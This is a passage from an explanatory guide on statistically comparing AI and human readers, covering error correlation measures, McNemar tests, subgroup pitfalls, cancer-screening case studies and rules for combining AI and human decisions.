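If the AI produces a score, researchers can make the comparison fairer by choosing a cut-off that gives the AI the same specificity as the human, then comparing their sensitivities. They can also match the number of flags. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) did something similar in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, which compared language models' own verdicts on claims with those of probes, simple classifiers that use the models' internal activity. The models tended to answer "yes", so the team moved the cut-off until the models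 accepted as many claims as the probes did.

Without this correction, the bias towards "yes" also affects how often errors coincide. In just over half of the pairs of models, the two error rates on false claims added up to more than 100%, so some of their errors had to coincide, whatever else the models had in common.

### Measuring error dependence

The two readers in the main example share 90 errors, against the 36 expected if their errors were unrelated. Shi and colleagues call the difference the excess joint error, here 54 cases or 5.4 percentage points, and show how it reduces complementarity:

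human-only-correct share = (human accuracy × AI error rate) − excess joint error

If the human's and the AI's errors were unrelated, the human would be right on the same share of the AI's 150 errors as of all cases, which is 76%, or 114 errors. The excess of 54 shared errors lowers this to the 60 in the table, or 40%.

The size of the excess depends on how many errors there are to share, so researchers usually rescale it. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables, here whether each reader was wrong:

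φ = excess joint error ÷ √[AI error rate × AI accuracy × human error rate × human accuracy]

For the example, φ is 0.054 ÷ 0.1525, or 0.35. Zero means the errors are unrelated, but φ can reach 1 only when the readers are equally accurate. Even if all of the AI's 150 errors were among the human's 240, φ would be 0.75. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also divide φ by the highest value the error rates allow, which gives 0.47 here.

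A second measure comes from Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, who wanted to know whether people and image-recognition programs fail on the same pictures. Their "error consistency" is Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, applied to whether each reader was right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two readers agree in this sense when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 79% of the cases in the example. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree in 0.85 × 0.76 + 0.15 × 0.24 = 68.2% of cases. Kappa is therefore (0.79 − 0.682) ÷ (1 − 0.682), or 0.34.

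Medical studies more often report kappa on the raw answers, which doesn't measure how much the errors overlap. In the example the AI flags 290 patients and the human 330, so chance agreement on the answers is 57.1% and kappa is 0.51. This figure is higher because readers who are often right will often give the same answer. If two readers are each right on 95% of the sick and 95% of the healthy, and their errors are unrelated, they still agree on 90.5% of cases. In a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, kappa on their answers is then 0.81. Two readers can therefore be reported as having "almost perfect agreement" even when their errors overlap no more than chance would produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reject kappa on raw answers as a measure of similarity for this reason.

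Error consistency depends partly on the readers' accuracies, and it is zero if one reader never errs, however the other performs. It is also imprecise in small samples. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, recommend bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the cases with replacement and recalculating kappa each time to see how much it varies. In their simulations, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases. They advise collecting at least 1,000 cases and choosing tasks on which accuracy is around 75% and no more than 90%. For the invented example, a standard formula gives an interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.41.

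Klein and colleagues then rechecked a well-known comparison of 52 image-recognition models with human observers. People's errors still resembled each other's more than they resembled the models'. However, each model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the data could not show which models erred most like people. The same caution applies to choosing an AI partner for a human reader by comparing two values of kappa or φ.

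When a question has more than two possible answers, error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues count them as disagreement and also use the probabilities a model assigns to each answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. That measure is useless for yes/no questions, where it is always 100%.

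Both papers found that more accurate language models make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found more overlap between the errors of models from the same developer. Current models' errors may be less similar to human errors than to each other's. On Shi and colleagues' oversight tasks, φ was 0.41 for pairs of a human committee and a model, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini.

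Some of that correlation may arise because certain cases are hard for both readers. Suppose a test contains 500 easy cases, on which each of two readers errs 5% of the time, and 500 hard ones, on which each errs 40% of the time. Even if their errors are unrelated within each group, they will share about 81 errors, against 51 expected from their overall error rates, and φ will be 0.18. These shared errors are just as harmful to a workflow, but they do not show that the readers have the same blind spots. Calculating φ within groups of similar cases helps separate the two explanations. In the earlier example, φ is 0.21 among the sick and 0.39 among the healthy, so false alarms coincide more than missed cases do.

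A partner with less correlated errors is also not necessarily better. Gorbett and colleagues used probes to get verdicts on false statements from pairs of language models. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, that share rose slightly. Lowering the correlation does not remove the part of the overlap that comes from the error rates themselves. In the invented example, cutting φ from 0.35 to 0.25 would reduce the shared errors from 90 to about 74, while cutting the AI's errors from 150 to 100 at the same φ would reduce them to about 69.

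### Repeated readings, small counts and subgroups

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs of answers are independent. Studies often break this assumption by using several answers from the same person. If ten radiologists each read the same 100 scans, there are 1,000 pairs but only 100 AI answers, so one scan that the AI misreads can add ten cases to the human-only-correct count.

Researchers can correct for this by treating each reader as a cluster. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which compared patients' answers about their past with their relatives' answers, uses an adjustment by Durkalski and colleagues. When every reader has the same number of cases, it reduces to

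adjusted χ² = (sum of the readers' differences)² ÷ (sum of the squared differences)

where a reader's difference is the number of AI-only-correct cases minus the number of human-only-correct cases. Suppose that ten radiologists each read 100 of the cases in the invented example. If the AI leads each of them by nine cases, the adjusted χ² is 10.0, still strong evidence but much weaker than the original 38.6. If the AI leads two of them by 40 and 35, three by 5 each and the rest by none, the total lead is still 90 but the adjusted χ² is only 2.8, with a P-value of about 0.09. The AI has then beaten two weak radiologists, which is poor evidence that it would beat radiologists in general.

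The right cluster depends on the study design. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* groups arbitrations by the pair of readers who carried them out. In the retinal study, 6,904 photographs came from 2,593 patients, but Baek and colleagues no longer had the identifiers linking photographs to patients. They could not correct for clustering, so their P-values may be too small.

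Repeated runs of a model create the same problem. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of how software agents handle memory, runs each task three times, and one of its analyses takes the majority result so that each task counts once. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents act only when authorised, warns against pooling results from several models on the same scenarios, because each scenario would then count once per model.

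A majority vote among people solves the problem of repeated readings, but it also replaces the individual human reader with a group, and larger groups usually vote more accurately. On one dataset, Shi and colleagues found that old ratings had been included by mistake in the group working without AI help. This gave that group about seven answers per question, against three for the groups with help, and reversed the apparent effect of the help. They removed the old ratings.

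When there are few discordant cases, the choice between versions of McNemar's test can decide whether a result is significant. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a robotics paper, follows the common rule of using the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant cases and otherwise a chi-squared test with a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference between the two discordant counts before squaring it. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends against both tests. In a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant, eight changed status, seven in one direction and one in the other. The exact test gives P = 0.070, and the uncorrected chi-squared test gives P = 0.034.

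The exact test is conservative when counts are small because only a few P-values are possible. Five discordant cases that all fall on the same side give 0.0625, so five cases can never reach the 5% level. Fagerland and colleagues prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact P-value and gives 0.039 for the children. They calculated both tests' false-positive rates in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%, while the exact test's never exceeded 3.7%, so the exact test misses more real differences. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, also notes that researchers often prefer mid-p in small to moderate samples.

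A non-significant result from a few discordant cases does not show that two readers are equally good. To support that claim, researchers should set a margin in advance and check that the confidence interval for the difference stays within it. The breast-screening study did this with a margin of 5 points. Baek and colleagues chose their margins only afterwards, which weakens their finding that the AI workflow was no worse.

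Testing many subgroups creates the opposite danger. If there are no real differences, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. *SudoBench* reports 270 McNemar tests without correction and presents each as a separate diagnostic, so its isolated significant results deserve little weight. Holm's correction, which the breast-screening study used, compares the smallest of 20 P-values with 0.05 ÷ 20, the next with 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on, stopping at the first that misses its threshold. These thresholds are hard to pass when counts are small. If the 210 discordant cases in the invented example were split evenly into 20 subgroups, each would have about ten, and the subgroup with the smallest P-value could pass the exact test only if all its cases fell on the same side.

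Separate P-values also can't show that two subgroups differ. A split of 40 to 15 is significant and one of 8 to 3 is not, although the proportions are identical. To test whether the split depends on the type of case, researchers should compare the proportions directly. In the invented example, the AI is right in 73% of the disagreements about sick patients and 71% of those about healthy ones, which is no evidence of a difference. In the robot tasks, the humans were right in 48 of 50 disagreements about unsafe tasks but only 1 of 16 about safe ones.

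### Research pitches: a small real example

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether AI could judge which research ideas would end up in the best journals. They turned 120 recent management articles into short pitches without methods or results. The AI and human readers placed each pitch in one of four tiers, and the reference standard was the tier of the journal that had published the article. The AI was a pair of language models trained on earlier pitches and their outcomes. The humans were 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who each rated eight pitches. The team took the majority vote as the human answer and left out 31 pitches with tied votes.

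| | Invented example | Research pitches |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 89 |
| Both right | 700 | 24 |
| AI-only-correct | 150 | 32 |
| Human-only-correct | 60 | 13 |
| Both wrong | 90 | 20 |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 2.5 (1.9 to 3.4) | 2.5 (1.3 to 4.7) |
| Accuracy difference in points (95% interval) | 9 (6.2 to 11.8) | 21 (7 to 35) |
| Shared errors expected if unrelated | 36 | 19.3 |
| φ | 0.35 | 0.03 |
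| Error consistency | 0.34 | 0.03 |

Gong and colleagues report a continuity-corrected χ² of 7.20, with P = 0.007. The exact test also gives P = 0.007, and its mid-p version gives 0.005. The result remains significant after correction for the team's four comparisons, so the AI's lead on these 89 pitches is unlikely to be due to chance. But the test treats the pitches as independent, even though each expert's votes affected several of them.

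The AI's errors were almost independent of the experts' errors. They shared 20 errors, and independent readers with the same accuracies would share about 19. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few cases, and the interval for error consistency runs from about −0.16 to 0.22. At least one of the two was right in 77.5% of cases (the oracle ceiling), compared with 62.9% for the AI alone and 41.6% for the experts alone.

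Guessing also produces unrelated errors, so the opportunity for complementarity may be smaller than it looks. Individual experts agreed on the exact tier only slightly more often than expected by chance. Random picks would be right on about eight of the AI's 33 errors, and the experts were right on 13. Much of the possible improvement up to the ceiling may therefore come from lucky answers that no router could identify in advance.

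The threshold confound may also explain some of the AI's lead. The experts agreed moderately well on which pitches were better, but they drew the boundaries between tiers in different places, and their majority votes clustered in the middle tiers. The models had learned where those boundaries usually fall from 4,479 labelled examples, so an expert could rank the pitches as well as the AI does and still score lower on exact tiers. Asking which of two pitches is better would avoid this problem. Gong and colleagues gave that task to several models, and one they had trained was right on 84.3% of 300 pairs. They report no results for the experts on this task.

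## Finding out what kinds of case each reader misses

To find out which cases a workflow should treat differently, researchers record each case's features, such as the size of a tumour or the topic of a possibly deceptive message, and look for features that are more common among the cases one reader gets wrong. These features make up that reader's error profile. A false profile is easy to produce, because any 20 cases will have something in common if researchers check enough features.

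### Describing the cases

Researchers should choose the features before they look at the discordant cases, since a list made afterwards tends to contain whatever stood out. They should also note which features a reader can see when reading the mammogram. Breast density is visible then, but the biological type of a tumour is known only after a biopsy, so no workflow can use it to decide who should read the mammogram.

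The person who codes the features should not know which reader was wrong. A radiologist who knows that colleagues overlooked a cancer may be inclined to call it faint.

Researchers also need to compare the discordant cases with all the others. Suppose the 1,000 cases in the invented example are chest X-rays and 200 of them show old scars.

| | Both right | AI-only-correct | Human-only-correct | Both wrong | AI right | Human right |
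|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **200 with scars** | 100 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 130 (65%) | 130 (65%) |
| **800 without scars** | 600 | 120 | 30 | 50 | 720 (90%) | 630 (79%) |

Scars appear in half of the cases that only the human got right, but in only a fifth of those that only the AI got right. This difference doesn't justify giving all the scarred X-rays to the human, because the two readers are equally accurate on them. Doing so would gain 30 correct readings and lose 30. Scars make X-rays harder for both readers, and the AI loses its usual advantage in accuracy when they are present.

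Even a feature that passes these checks may not cause the errors. The scarred X-rays might come mostly from one hospital, where an old machine is the real cause. Researchers can sometimes test a suspected cause by changing only that feature, for example by photographing the same skin lesion again in better focus. Either way, they should confirm the pattern on cases that weren't used to find it, preferably from another site.

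### Would another person have missed it too?

People are inconsistent, as Yerushalmy's tuberculosis readers were, so when only the AI gets a case right, the same person would sometimes have got it right on another day. In other cases, most colleagues would have got it right. A second human reading would correct many of these errors without AI, so researchers should compare the AI's corrections with those made by a second person, or by the same person reading again.

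A panel of human readers allows a finer comparison, because each case can be scored by how many of them get it right. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of image-recognition models, scores each image by the share of ten people who recognise it, then measures how closely a model's errors follow that score. Repeating the calculation for each person shows how closely a typical human's errors follow it, and the model can be judged against that. Geirhos and colleagues recommend showing the cases to each person in a different random order. If everyone sees the same order, people who tire towards the end will make errors on the same cases, and those cases will look harder than they are.

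In *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, Soerensen, Froeslev-Friis and colleagues (2026) asked 228 anaesthetists to grade how ill the patients in 20 written cases were before surgery. They also gave the cases to four AI systems, nine times each, to compare each system with itself. The scale has no objective right answer, so the reference for each case was the grade that the most anaesthetists chose. The AI systems' usual answers matched it in 15 to 18 of the 20 cases. On average, only about 62% of the anaesthetists chose the reference grade, so a typical anaesthetist differed from it more often than any of the AI systems did.

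The AI systems mostly disagreed with the reference where the anaesthetists disagreed with each other. In the seven cases where fewer than 55% of the anaesthetists chose the same grade, the four systems differed from the reference in 9 of 28 comparisons. In the other 13 cases, they differed in 4 of 52. These counts are approximate because the paper's text and tables classify some cases differently. In one case, 54% of the anaesthetists chose grade III and 35% chose grade IV, while three of the four AI systems usually chose IV. One of them, Claude, gave the same grade in all nine runs of every case, but this consistency doesn't show whether grade III or grade IV is right.

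Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, started with the AI's errors and asked whether experts shared them. They trained five image-recognition networks to diagnose magnified photographs of skin lesions, and all five got the same 823 photographs wrong. When the team shuffled each network's errors at random among the photographs, the five rarely had more than three errors in common. The real overlap is too large to be chance, but it may have arisen because the photographs were hard or because the networks learned the same mistakes from the same training data.

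Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of the photographs that every network had got wrong and 80 that every network had got right. Where they reached a majority diagnosis, it was correct for 29.6% of the photographs the networks had got wrong and 66.2% of those they had got right. The dermatologists also agreed less on the photographs the networks had got wrong. Many of these photographs are therefore hard for people too, though the contrast between the groups is exaggerated because the team left out all the photographs on which the networks disagreed. Wrong labels probably explain few of the errors, because tissue samples had confirmed 245 of the 254 labels the team could trace for the difficult photographs. Poor image quality explains some of the errors. The dermatologists had trouble with 18 photographs that were blurred or otherwise poor, which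 were more common in the difficult group, and for these a better photograph might help more than another reader.

The dermatologists' apparent advantage over the networks in recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, may be little more than a tendency to choose the most dangerous diagnosis. A majority of the dermatologists agreed on a diagnosis for 152 of the difficult photographs. The majority was right on 45 of these, and 31 of the 45 were melanomas. But it diagnosed melanoma in 64 of the 152 and was wrong in 33 of those.

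Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection*, found a similar tendency among radiologists, who mostly erred by calling early tumours advanced (overstaging). The radiologists and the AI used CT scans of 46 patients to decide whether a rectal tumour had grown through the muscle of the bowel wall, and the reference standard was an examination of the tumour after surgery. The radiologists were right in 38 cases and the AI in 37. Seven of the radiologists' eight errors were overstaging, while the AI overstaged four patients and understaged five.

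Much of this contrast could come from different cut-offs for calling a tumour advanced. The radiologists recognised more of the advanced tumours than the AI (18 of 19, against 14) but fewer of the early ones (20 of 27, against 23). With only 17 errors in total, a difference this large in the direction of the errors would also arise by chance about 13% of the time.

Tsai and colleagues suggest treating agreement between the two readers as a sign of high confidence, because they report that both were right in 33 of the 35 cases where the readers agreed. However, the published totals imply that the correct number is 32. The readers gave 75 correct answers in total. Eleven of these came from the 11 patients on whom they disagreed, since one reader was right each time. The other 64 must come from 32 patients on whom both were right. Both readers were therefore wrong in the other three cases where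 they agreed, and treating agreement as a sign of high confidence would have hidden these errors.

### Ten cancers that only the AI found

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested Transpara, a commercial AI, in the German screening programme. Two of ten radiologists independently read each woman's mammogram, and Transpara scored it from 1 to 10. If either radiologist found the mammogram suspicious, or Transpara gave it a 10, the two radiologists and a programme director met to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. The radiologists saw Transpara's result only at that meeting.

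Among 15,356 women, the study found 115 breast cancers.

| | AI flagged the cancer | AI missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At least one radiologist flagged it** | 92 | 13 | 105 |
| **Both radiologists missed it** | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | 102 | 13 | 115 |

The zero in the table results from the study's design. A woman had further tests only if a radiologist or the program flagged her mammogram, and Lehnen and colleagues did not follow the women for long enough to find cancers that appeared later. Cancers that all three readers missed were therefore never counted, so the readers' combined sensitivity had to be 100%. Lehnen and colleagues cite a detection rate of about 70% for the German programme. If the two radiologists matched that rate here, their 105 cancers would imply about 150 in total, and the sensitivity of all three readers combined would be about 77%.

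AI and human readers can miss many of the same cancers, when a study is able to find them. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 454 women who developed cancer in one breast after having had it in the other. Doctors had found many of these cancers by ultrasound or other means. On the mammograms alone, the radiologists and a different program, Lunit INSIGHT, both missed 145 of the 454. Most of these women had dense breasts, which make mammograms harder to read, so the share missed by both would probably be lower in ordinary screening.

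In the German study, nine of the ten cancers that only the AI found were invasive, meaning they had grown into the surrounding tissue. All nine were "Luminal-A-like", a type that responds to hormones and usually grows slowly. This type made up 59 of the 99 invasive cancers in the study, so nine picked at random would all belong to it less than 1% of the time. Of the 11 invasive cancers the AI missed, six were also Luminal-A-like, about the same proportion as among all invasive cancers. Four were triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks the three receptors many breast cancer drugs act on. Only 12 of the 99 were triple-negative, so 11 picked at random would include at least four about 3% of the time.

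Lehnen and colleagues also compared the AI with an average radiologist, calculated from the results of the individual readers. The groups in the table overlap.

| Type of cancer | Number | AI found | Average radiologist found | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All breast cancers | 115 | 102 (89%) | 87 (76%) | 0.01 |
| Luminal-A-like | 59 | 53 (90%) | 40 (68%) | 0.004 |
| Other invasive types | 40 | 35 (88%) | 36 (90%) | 0.7 |
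| Triple-negative | 12 | 8 (67%) | 10 (83%) | 0.6 |
| Lobular | 14 | 13 (93%) | 7 (50%) | 0.016 |
| Invasive, up to 10 mm | 39 | 36 (92%) | 28 (72%) | 0.04 |
| Seen as distorted tissue | 36 | 33 (92%) | 24 (67%) | 0.02 |
| Seen only as a dense area | 35 | 29 (83%) | 28 (80%) | 1.0 |

Lobular cancers start in the glands that produce milk and often spread without forming a lump. Lehnen and colleagues describe the subgroup results as exploratory and did not correct them for multiple testing. Of the seven subgroups, only the Luminal-A-like result would be significant after Holm's correction. The gap for triple-negative cancers is two women.

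The average radiologist missed about 27.5 of the 115 cancers. A second radiologist caught 17.5 of these, and the AI caught 23. The second radiologist would also have caught 13 of the AI's 23, so more than half of the AI's apparent advantage over one radiologist came from simply having a second reading. The other ten are better evidence that the AI differs from people, although a third radiologist might have caught some of them too.

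The cancers the AI missed were not easy for people either. The averages imply that in nine of the 13 cases only one of the two radiologists found the cancer. Eight of the 13 scored 9, just below the cut-off. In another, the program gave a score of 10 but marked the wrong breast. The other four scored 7 or lower, and three of these were triple-negative. Although there are only three of them, these triple-negative cancers are the study's best evidence for a blind spot that a small change in the cut-off would not remove.

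Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, tested the same product in a larger study of 117,709 past Norwegian screening examinations, in which radiologists had found 737 cancers. Version 1.7, which the German study used, gave less than the top score to 8 of the 30 triple-negative cancers (27%) and 57 of the 416 Luminal A cancers (14%). This supports the German pattern, though with only 30 triple-negative cancers the difference is of borderline significance.

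The Norwegian data give less support to the idea that the AI adds only slow-growing cancers. Larsen and colleagues also studied 200 interval cancers, diagnosed within two years of screening, and version 1.7 gave 90 of the earlier mammograms the top score. Of the 84 invasive cancers of known type in this group, 34 were not Luminal A, including nine triple-negative ones, even though the Norwegian definition of Luminal A was broader than the German one. Some of these scores may have been due to chance, since the program gives its top score to a tenth of all mammograms and the team did not check whether it had marked the right spot.

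The recall meeting may explain part of the difference between the two studies. In Germany, a cancer that only the AI flagged counted only if the radiologists at the meeting then recalled the woman. An aggressive tumour still too faint to convince them would have gone uncounted and might have appeared later as an interval cancer. The nine Luminal-A-like cancers therefore partly reflect which findings radiologists will accept after the AI flags them.

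Finding the ten extra cancers also meant selecting more women who did not have cancer. The positive predictive value, the share of selected women who had cancer, fell from 7.5% to 5.1% among cases sent to the meeting, and from 15.2% to 13.7% among women recalled. These averages understate the change because they include the women whom the radiologists would have selected anyway. Adding the AI sent 861 more cases to the meeting and led to 149 more recalls, so only about 7% of the additional recalls found a cancer. The nine invasive cancers among the ten were of a slow-growing type, so some might never have caused harm.

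### Do radiologists miss small cancers or large ones?

In the German study, the AI's advantage over the average radiologist was in small cancers, and five of the nine invasive cancers that only the AI found measured 10 mm or less. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reached a different result using 26 cancers from earlier reading experiments, 15 that Lunit INSIGHT had missed and 11 that human readers had missed. The median size was 9 mm for the cancers the AI missed and 21 mm for those the human readers missed.

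One radiologist, who did not know which reader had missed each cancer, measured the sizes. The other features came from 14 radiologists who each described all 26 cancers, so the percentages are of descriptions, not of cancers. For example, the paper reports calcifications (small deposits of calcium) in 42 of 154 human-missed cancers and 38 of 210 AI-missed ones, but these totals are 11 and 15 cancers, each counted 14 times. Dividing by 14 gives the equivalent of 3.0 of 11 cancers and 2.7 of 15, which is hardly a difference. The radiologists also often disagreed about what they saw. The size comparison combines measurements from two views of the breast, so it can also count one cancer twice.

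Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict over size. The German sizes refer to the invasive tumour, whereas van Winkel and colleagues measured the suspicious area on the mammogram, which can be much larger when calcifications are spread through the breast. The programs and cut-offs also differed. In Germany, two radiologists had missed each cancer that only the AI found in routine screening. In the other study, a cancer counted as "human-missed" if a single reader missed it, even if others had found it. Ten of those 11 cancers came from one hospital in Padua, so the large median may reflect that hospital's patients or selection of cases.

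van Winkel and colleagues also compare the two groups of missed cancers only with each other. From a gap of 9 mm to 21 mm, nobody can tell whether the AI is poor at small cancers, the humans are poor at large ones, or both. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, give the missing baseline for a third program. All 95 cancers in their sample averaged 15.7 mm. The 15 that at least one of five radiologists missed averaged 16.2 mm, and the eight that the AI missed averaged 10.4 mm. The humans' misses were of ordinary size and the AI's were small.

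Larsen and colleagues found the same pattern for the AI in a larger sample. The invasive cancers that version 1.7 missed had a median size of 9 or 10 mm, depending on whether the newer version found them, compared with 13 mm for those that both versions found. The cancers these programs miss are therefore fairly likely to be smaller than those they find. The German study is only weak evidence against this, because the AI missed only three of its small cancers. The claim that radiologists miss unusually large cancers depends on 11 cases, nearly all from one hospital.

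### Using a profile in another setting

The most consistent pattern in these mammography studies is that radiologists tend to miss lobular cancers. In the German study, the AI found about six more of the 14 lobular cancers than the average radiologist did. In Jung and colleagues' study, the AI alone found eight lobular cancers and the radiologists alone found one. In Sossavi and colleagues' sample, 6 of the 15 cancers that a radiologist missed were lobular, compared with 15 of all 95 cancers. Each study has small numbers, but the three used different programs in different countries, and together they make it unlikely that the German result was due to chance.

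A finding like this justifies a modest change to a workflow. Radiologists can't know that a cancer is lobular before the biopsy, but they can see distorted tissue on the mammogram, and the German AI did better than the average radiologist on cancers that appeared this way. A screening programme could therefore ask radiologists to look again before they dismiss an AI's mark on distorted tissue, and test whether this finds more cancers. The same evidence cannot justify removing a human reader for other kinds of case, because that depends on how often the AI alone would miss cancers in those cases. Lehnen and colleagues worry that dropping a radiologist could mean missing triple-negative cancers, but they acknowledge that a large Swedish trial dropped one for low-scoring mammograms and found more cancers, both slow-growing and other types.

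The triple-negative pattern may not apply to other products. According to the medical news site ecancer, a Korean study of 1,097 invasive cancers found that Lunit INSIGHT missed 14.5% of triple-negative cancers, compared with 17.2% of luminal ones and 9% of those positive for HER2, a growth-promoting protein. Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers* reports that the second most common reason for the misses was a lesion outside the glandular tissue, for example in the fat behind it. The German profile does not include this feature, and an analysis limited to features chosen in advance cannot reveal patterns in others.

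Two AI programs can differ even when they read mammograms from the same women. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) looked for cancers that an AI had rated as high risk both two and four years before diagnosis. Lunit INSIGHT and a Norwegian program both gave 29 cancers this rating, while Lunit alone gave it to 14 and the Norwegian program alone to 18. At diagnosis, four of Lunit's 14 appeared only as calcifications, compared with none of the Norwegian program's 18.

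The cut-off also matters. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review, describes an earlier study of Transpara that set the cut-off at 5 instead of 10. At 5, the program missed only seven of 68 cancers. Six of the seven were masses with spiky edges, and none of the reported types suggests a particular problem with aggressive tumours.

Explanations are even less reliable. Jung and colleagues found that 68% of the cancers that only radiologists caught were in women whose earlier cancer had been treated by removing part of the breast, compared with 41% of those that only the AI caught. They suggest that radiologists are better at recognising distortions left by surgery. The difference may be real, but surgical scars are an unlikely cause, because the new cancers were in the other breast and the study excluded women who had already had tissue removed from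 it.

A profile can also become outdated when the developer updates the program. Of the 95 cancers that version 1.7 of Transpara missed in Norway, version 2.1 caught 58. Version 2.1 missed 48 in total, including 11 that the older version had caught. A hospital that had designed its workflow around the old version's misses would be guarding against many errors that no longer occurred. It would not know about the new ones until it tested the new version on stored mammograms with known outcomes.

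## Rules for combining the two answers

In the invented example of 1,000 patients, the AI is right in 85% of cases, the human in 76%, and at least one of them in 91%. A combination rule turns their answers into one decision, and a good rule would reach between 85% and 91%. Rules that use only the two answers barely get past 85%. To do better, a workflow needs more information about the disputed cases, such as a third person's opinion, the readers' confidence or a record of how both did on similar cases.

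### Acting on either flag, or only on both

If the workflow accepts every answer on which the AI and the human agree, it needs a rule only for patients flagged by the AI alone and patients flagged by the human alone. The rule can call each group positive or negative, so there are four possible rules: always follow the AI, always follow the human, call the patient positive if either reader flags them (the either-positive rule), or call the patient positive only if both do (the both-positive rule).

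| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| Follow the human | 72.5% | 76.9% | 76% | 1,000 |
| Either-positive | 92.5% | 71.3% | 75.5% | 710 to 1,000 |
| Both-positive | 65% | 90.6% | 85.5% | 290 to 1,000 |

The either-positive rule misses only the 15 sick patients whom both readers miss, but it clears only 570 of the 800 healthy patients, those whom both readers clear. The both-positive rule clears 725 of the healthy patients but catches only the 130 sick patients whom both readers flag.

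The both-positive rule has higher total accuracy than the AI, so it achieves complementarity by that measure. The two differ only on the 85 patients whom the AI alone flags, all of whom the rule classifies as negative. Of these patients, 45 are healthy and 40 are sick, so the rule gives five more correct answers than the AI, but its sensitivity is 20 percentage points lower, a trade few clinics would want.

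Accuracy treats a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad, but the best rule depends on how much worse one is than the other. The both-positive rule gives 45 fewer false alarms than the AI but misses 40 more sick patients, so it is better only if a missed patient is less than 1.1 times as bad as a false alarm. The either-positive rule finds 15 more sick patients than the AI but gives 110 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed patient is more than 7.3 times as bad. Between those two values, the clinic does best to follow the AI.

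The choice of rule also depends on how common the disease is. Campagner and colleagues note that requiring both flags may work better when disease is rare, and acting on either flag may work better when it is common. With the error rates in the example, the both-positive rule is more accurate than the AI alone when fewer than about 22% of patients are sick, and the either-positive rule is more accurate than the AI alone when more than about 65% are. But accuracy is a poor guide when disease is rare, because if 1% of patients are sick, a rule that clears everyone is right 99% of the time.

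Both rules can save the human reader time if the AI reads first. Under the either-positive rule, the human needs to review only the 710 patients the AI cleared, and under the both-positive rule, only the 290 it flagged. But the human then knows the AI's answer before starting and may read differently as a result.

A clinic should also check whether lowering the AI's cut-off would work as well as the either-positive rule. If the AI alone reached 92.5% sensitivity at a lower cut-off, with a specificity above 71.3%, the either-positive rule would take up human readers' time and produce more false positives.

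### Sending disputes to an arbiter

An arbiter examines the disputed patients individually. In the example, the readers agree correctly on 700 cases and disagree on 210. If the arbiter settles a proportion r of the disputes correctly,

correct answers = 700 + 210r

To beat the AI, this must exceed 850, so r must be greater than 150 ÷ 210, or 71.4%, which is the share of disputes in which the AI is right. In general, to beat the better reader, an arbiter must be right in more of the disputes than that reader is. A perfect arbiter would reach the oracle ceiling of 910, with the sensitivity of the either-positive rule and the specificity of the both-positive rule.

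The arbiter should also be compared with the both-positive rule, which settles 155 of the 210 disputes correctly (73.8%) without another reading. An arbiter who is right in 72% of disputes would be slightly less accurate than the rule and would raise the number of human readings from 1,000 to 1,210. The clinic might still prefer the arbiter for the sake of sensitivity.

An arbiter's usual accuracy is a poor estimate of r, because disputed cases tend to be harder than average and the arbiter may share the first reader's blind spots. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, give a formula for the case in which all errors are unrelated. One human and the AI answer independently, and a second human of the same ability decides when they disagree. With human accuracy h and AI accuracy a,

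accuracy = ha + h[h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)]

human readings per case = 1 + [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)]

If the human is right 76% of the time and the AI 85%, the procedure's accuracy would be 88.8%. The formula implies that the procedure beats the AI whenever the square of the human's odds of being right exceeds the AI's odds. This human's odds are about 3.2 to 1, or about 10 to 1 when squared, so the procedure would beat any AI that was less than 91% accurate.

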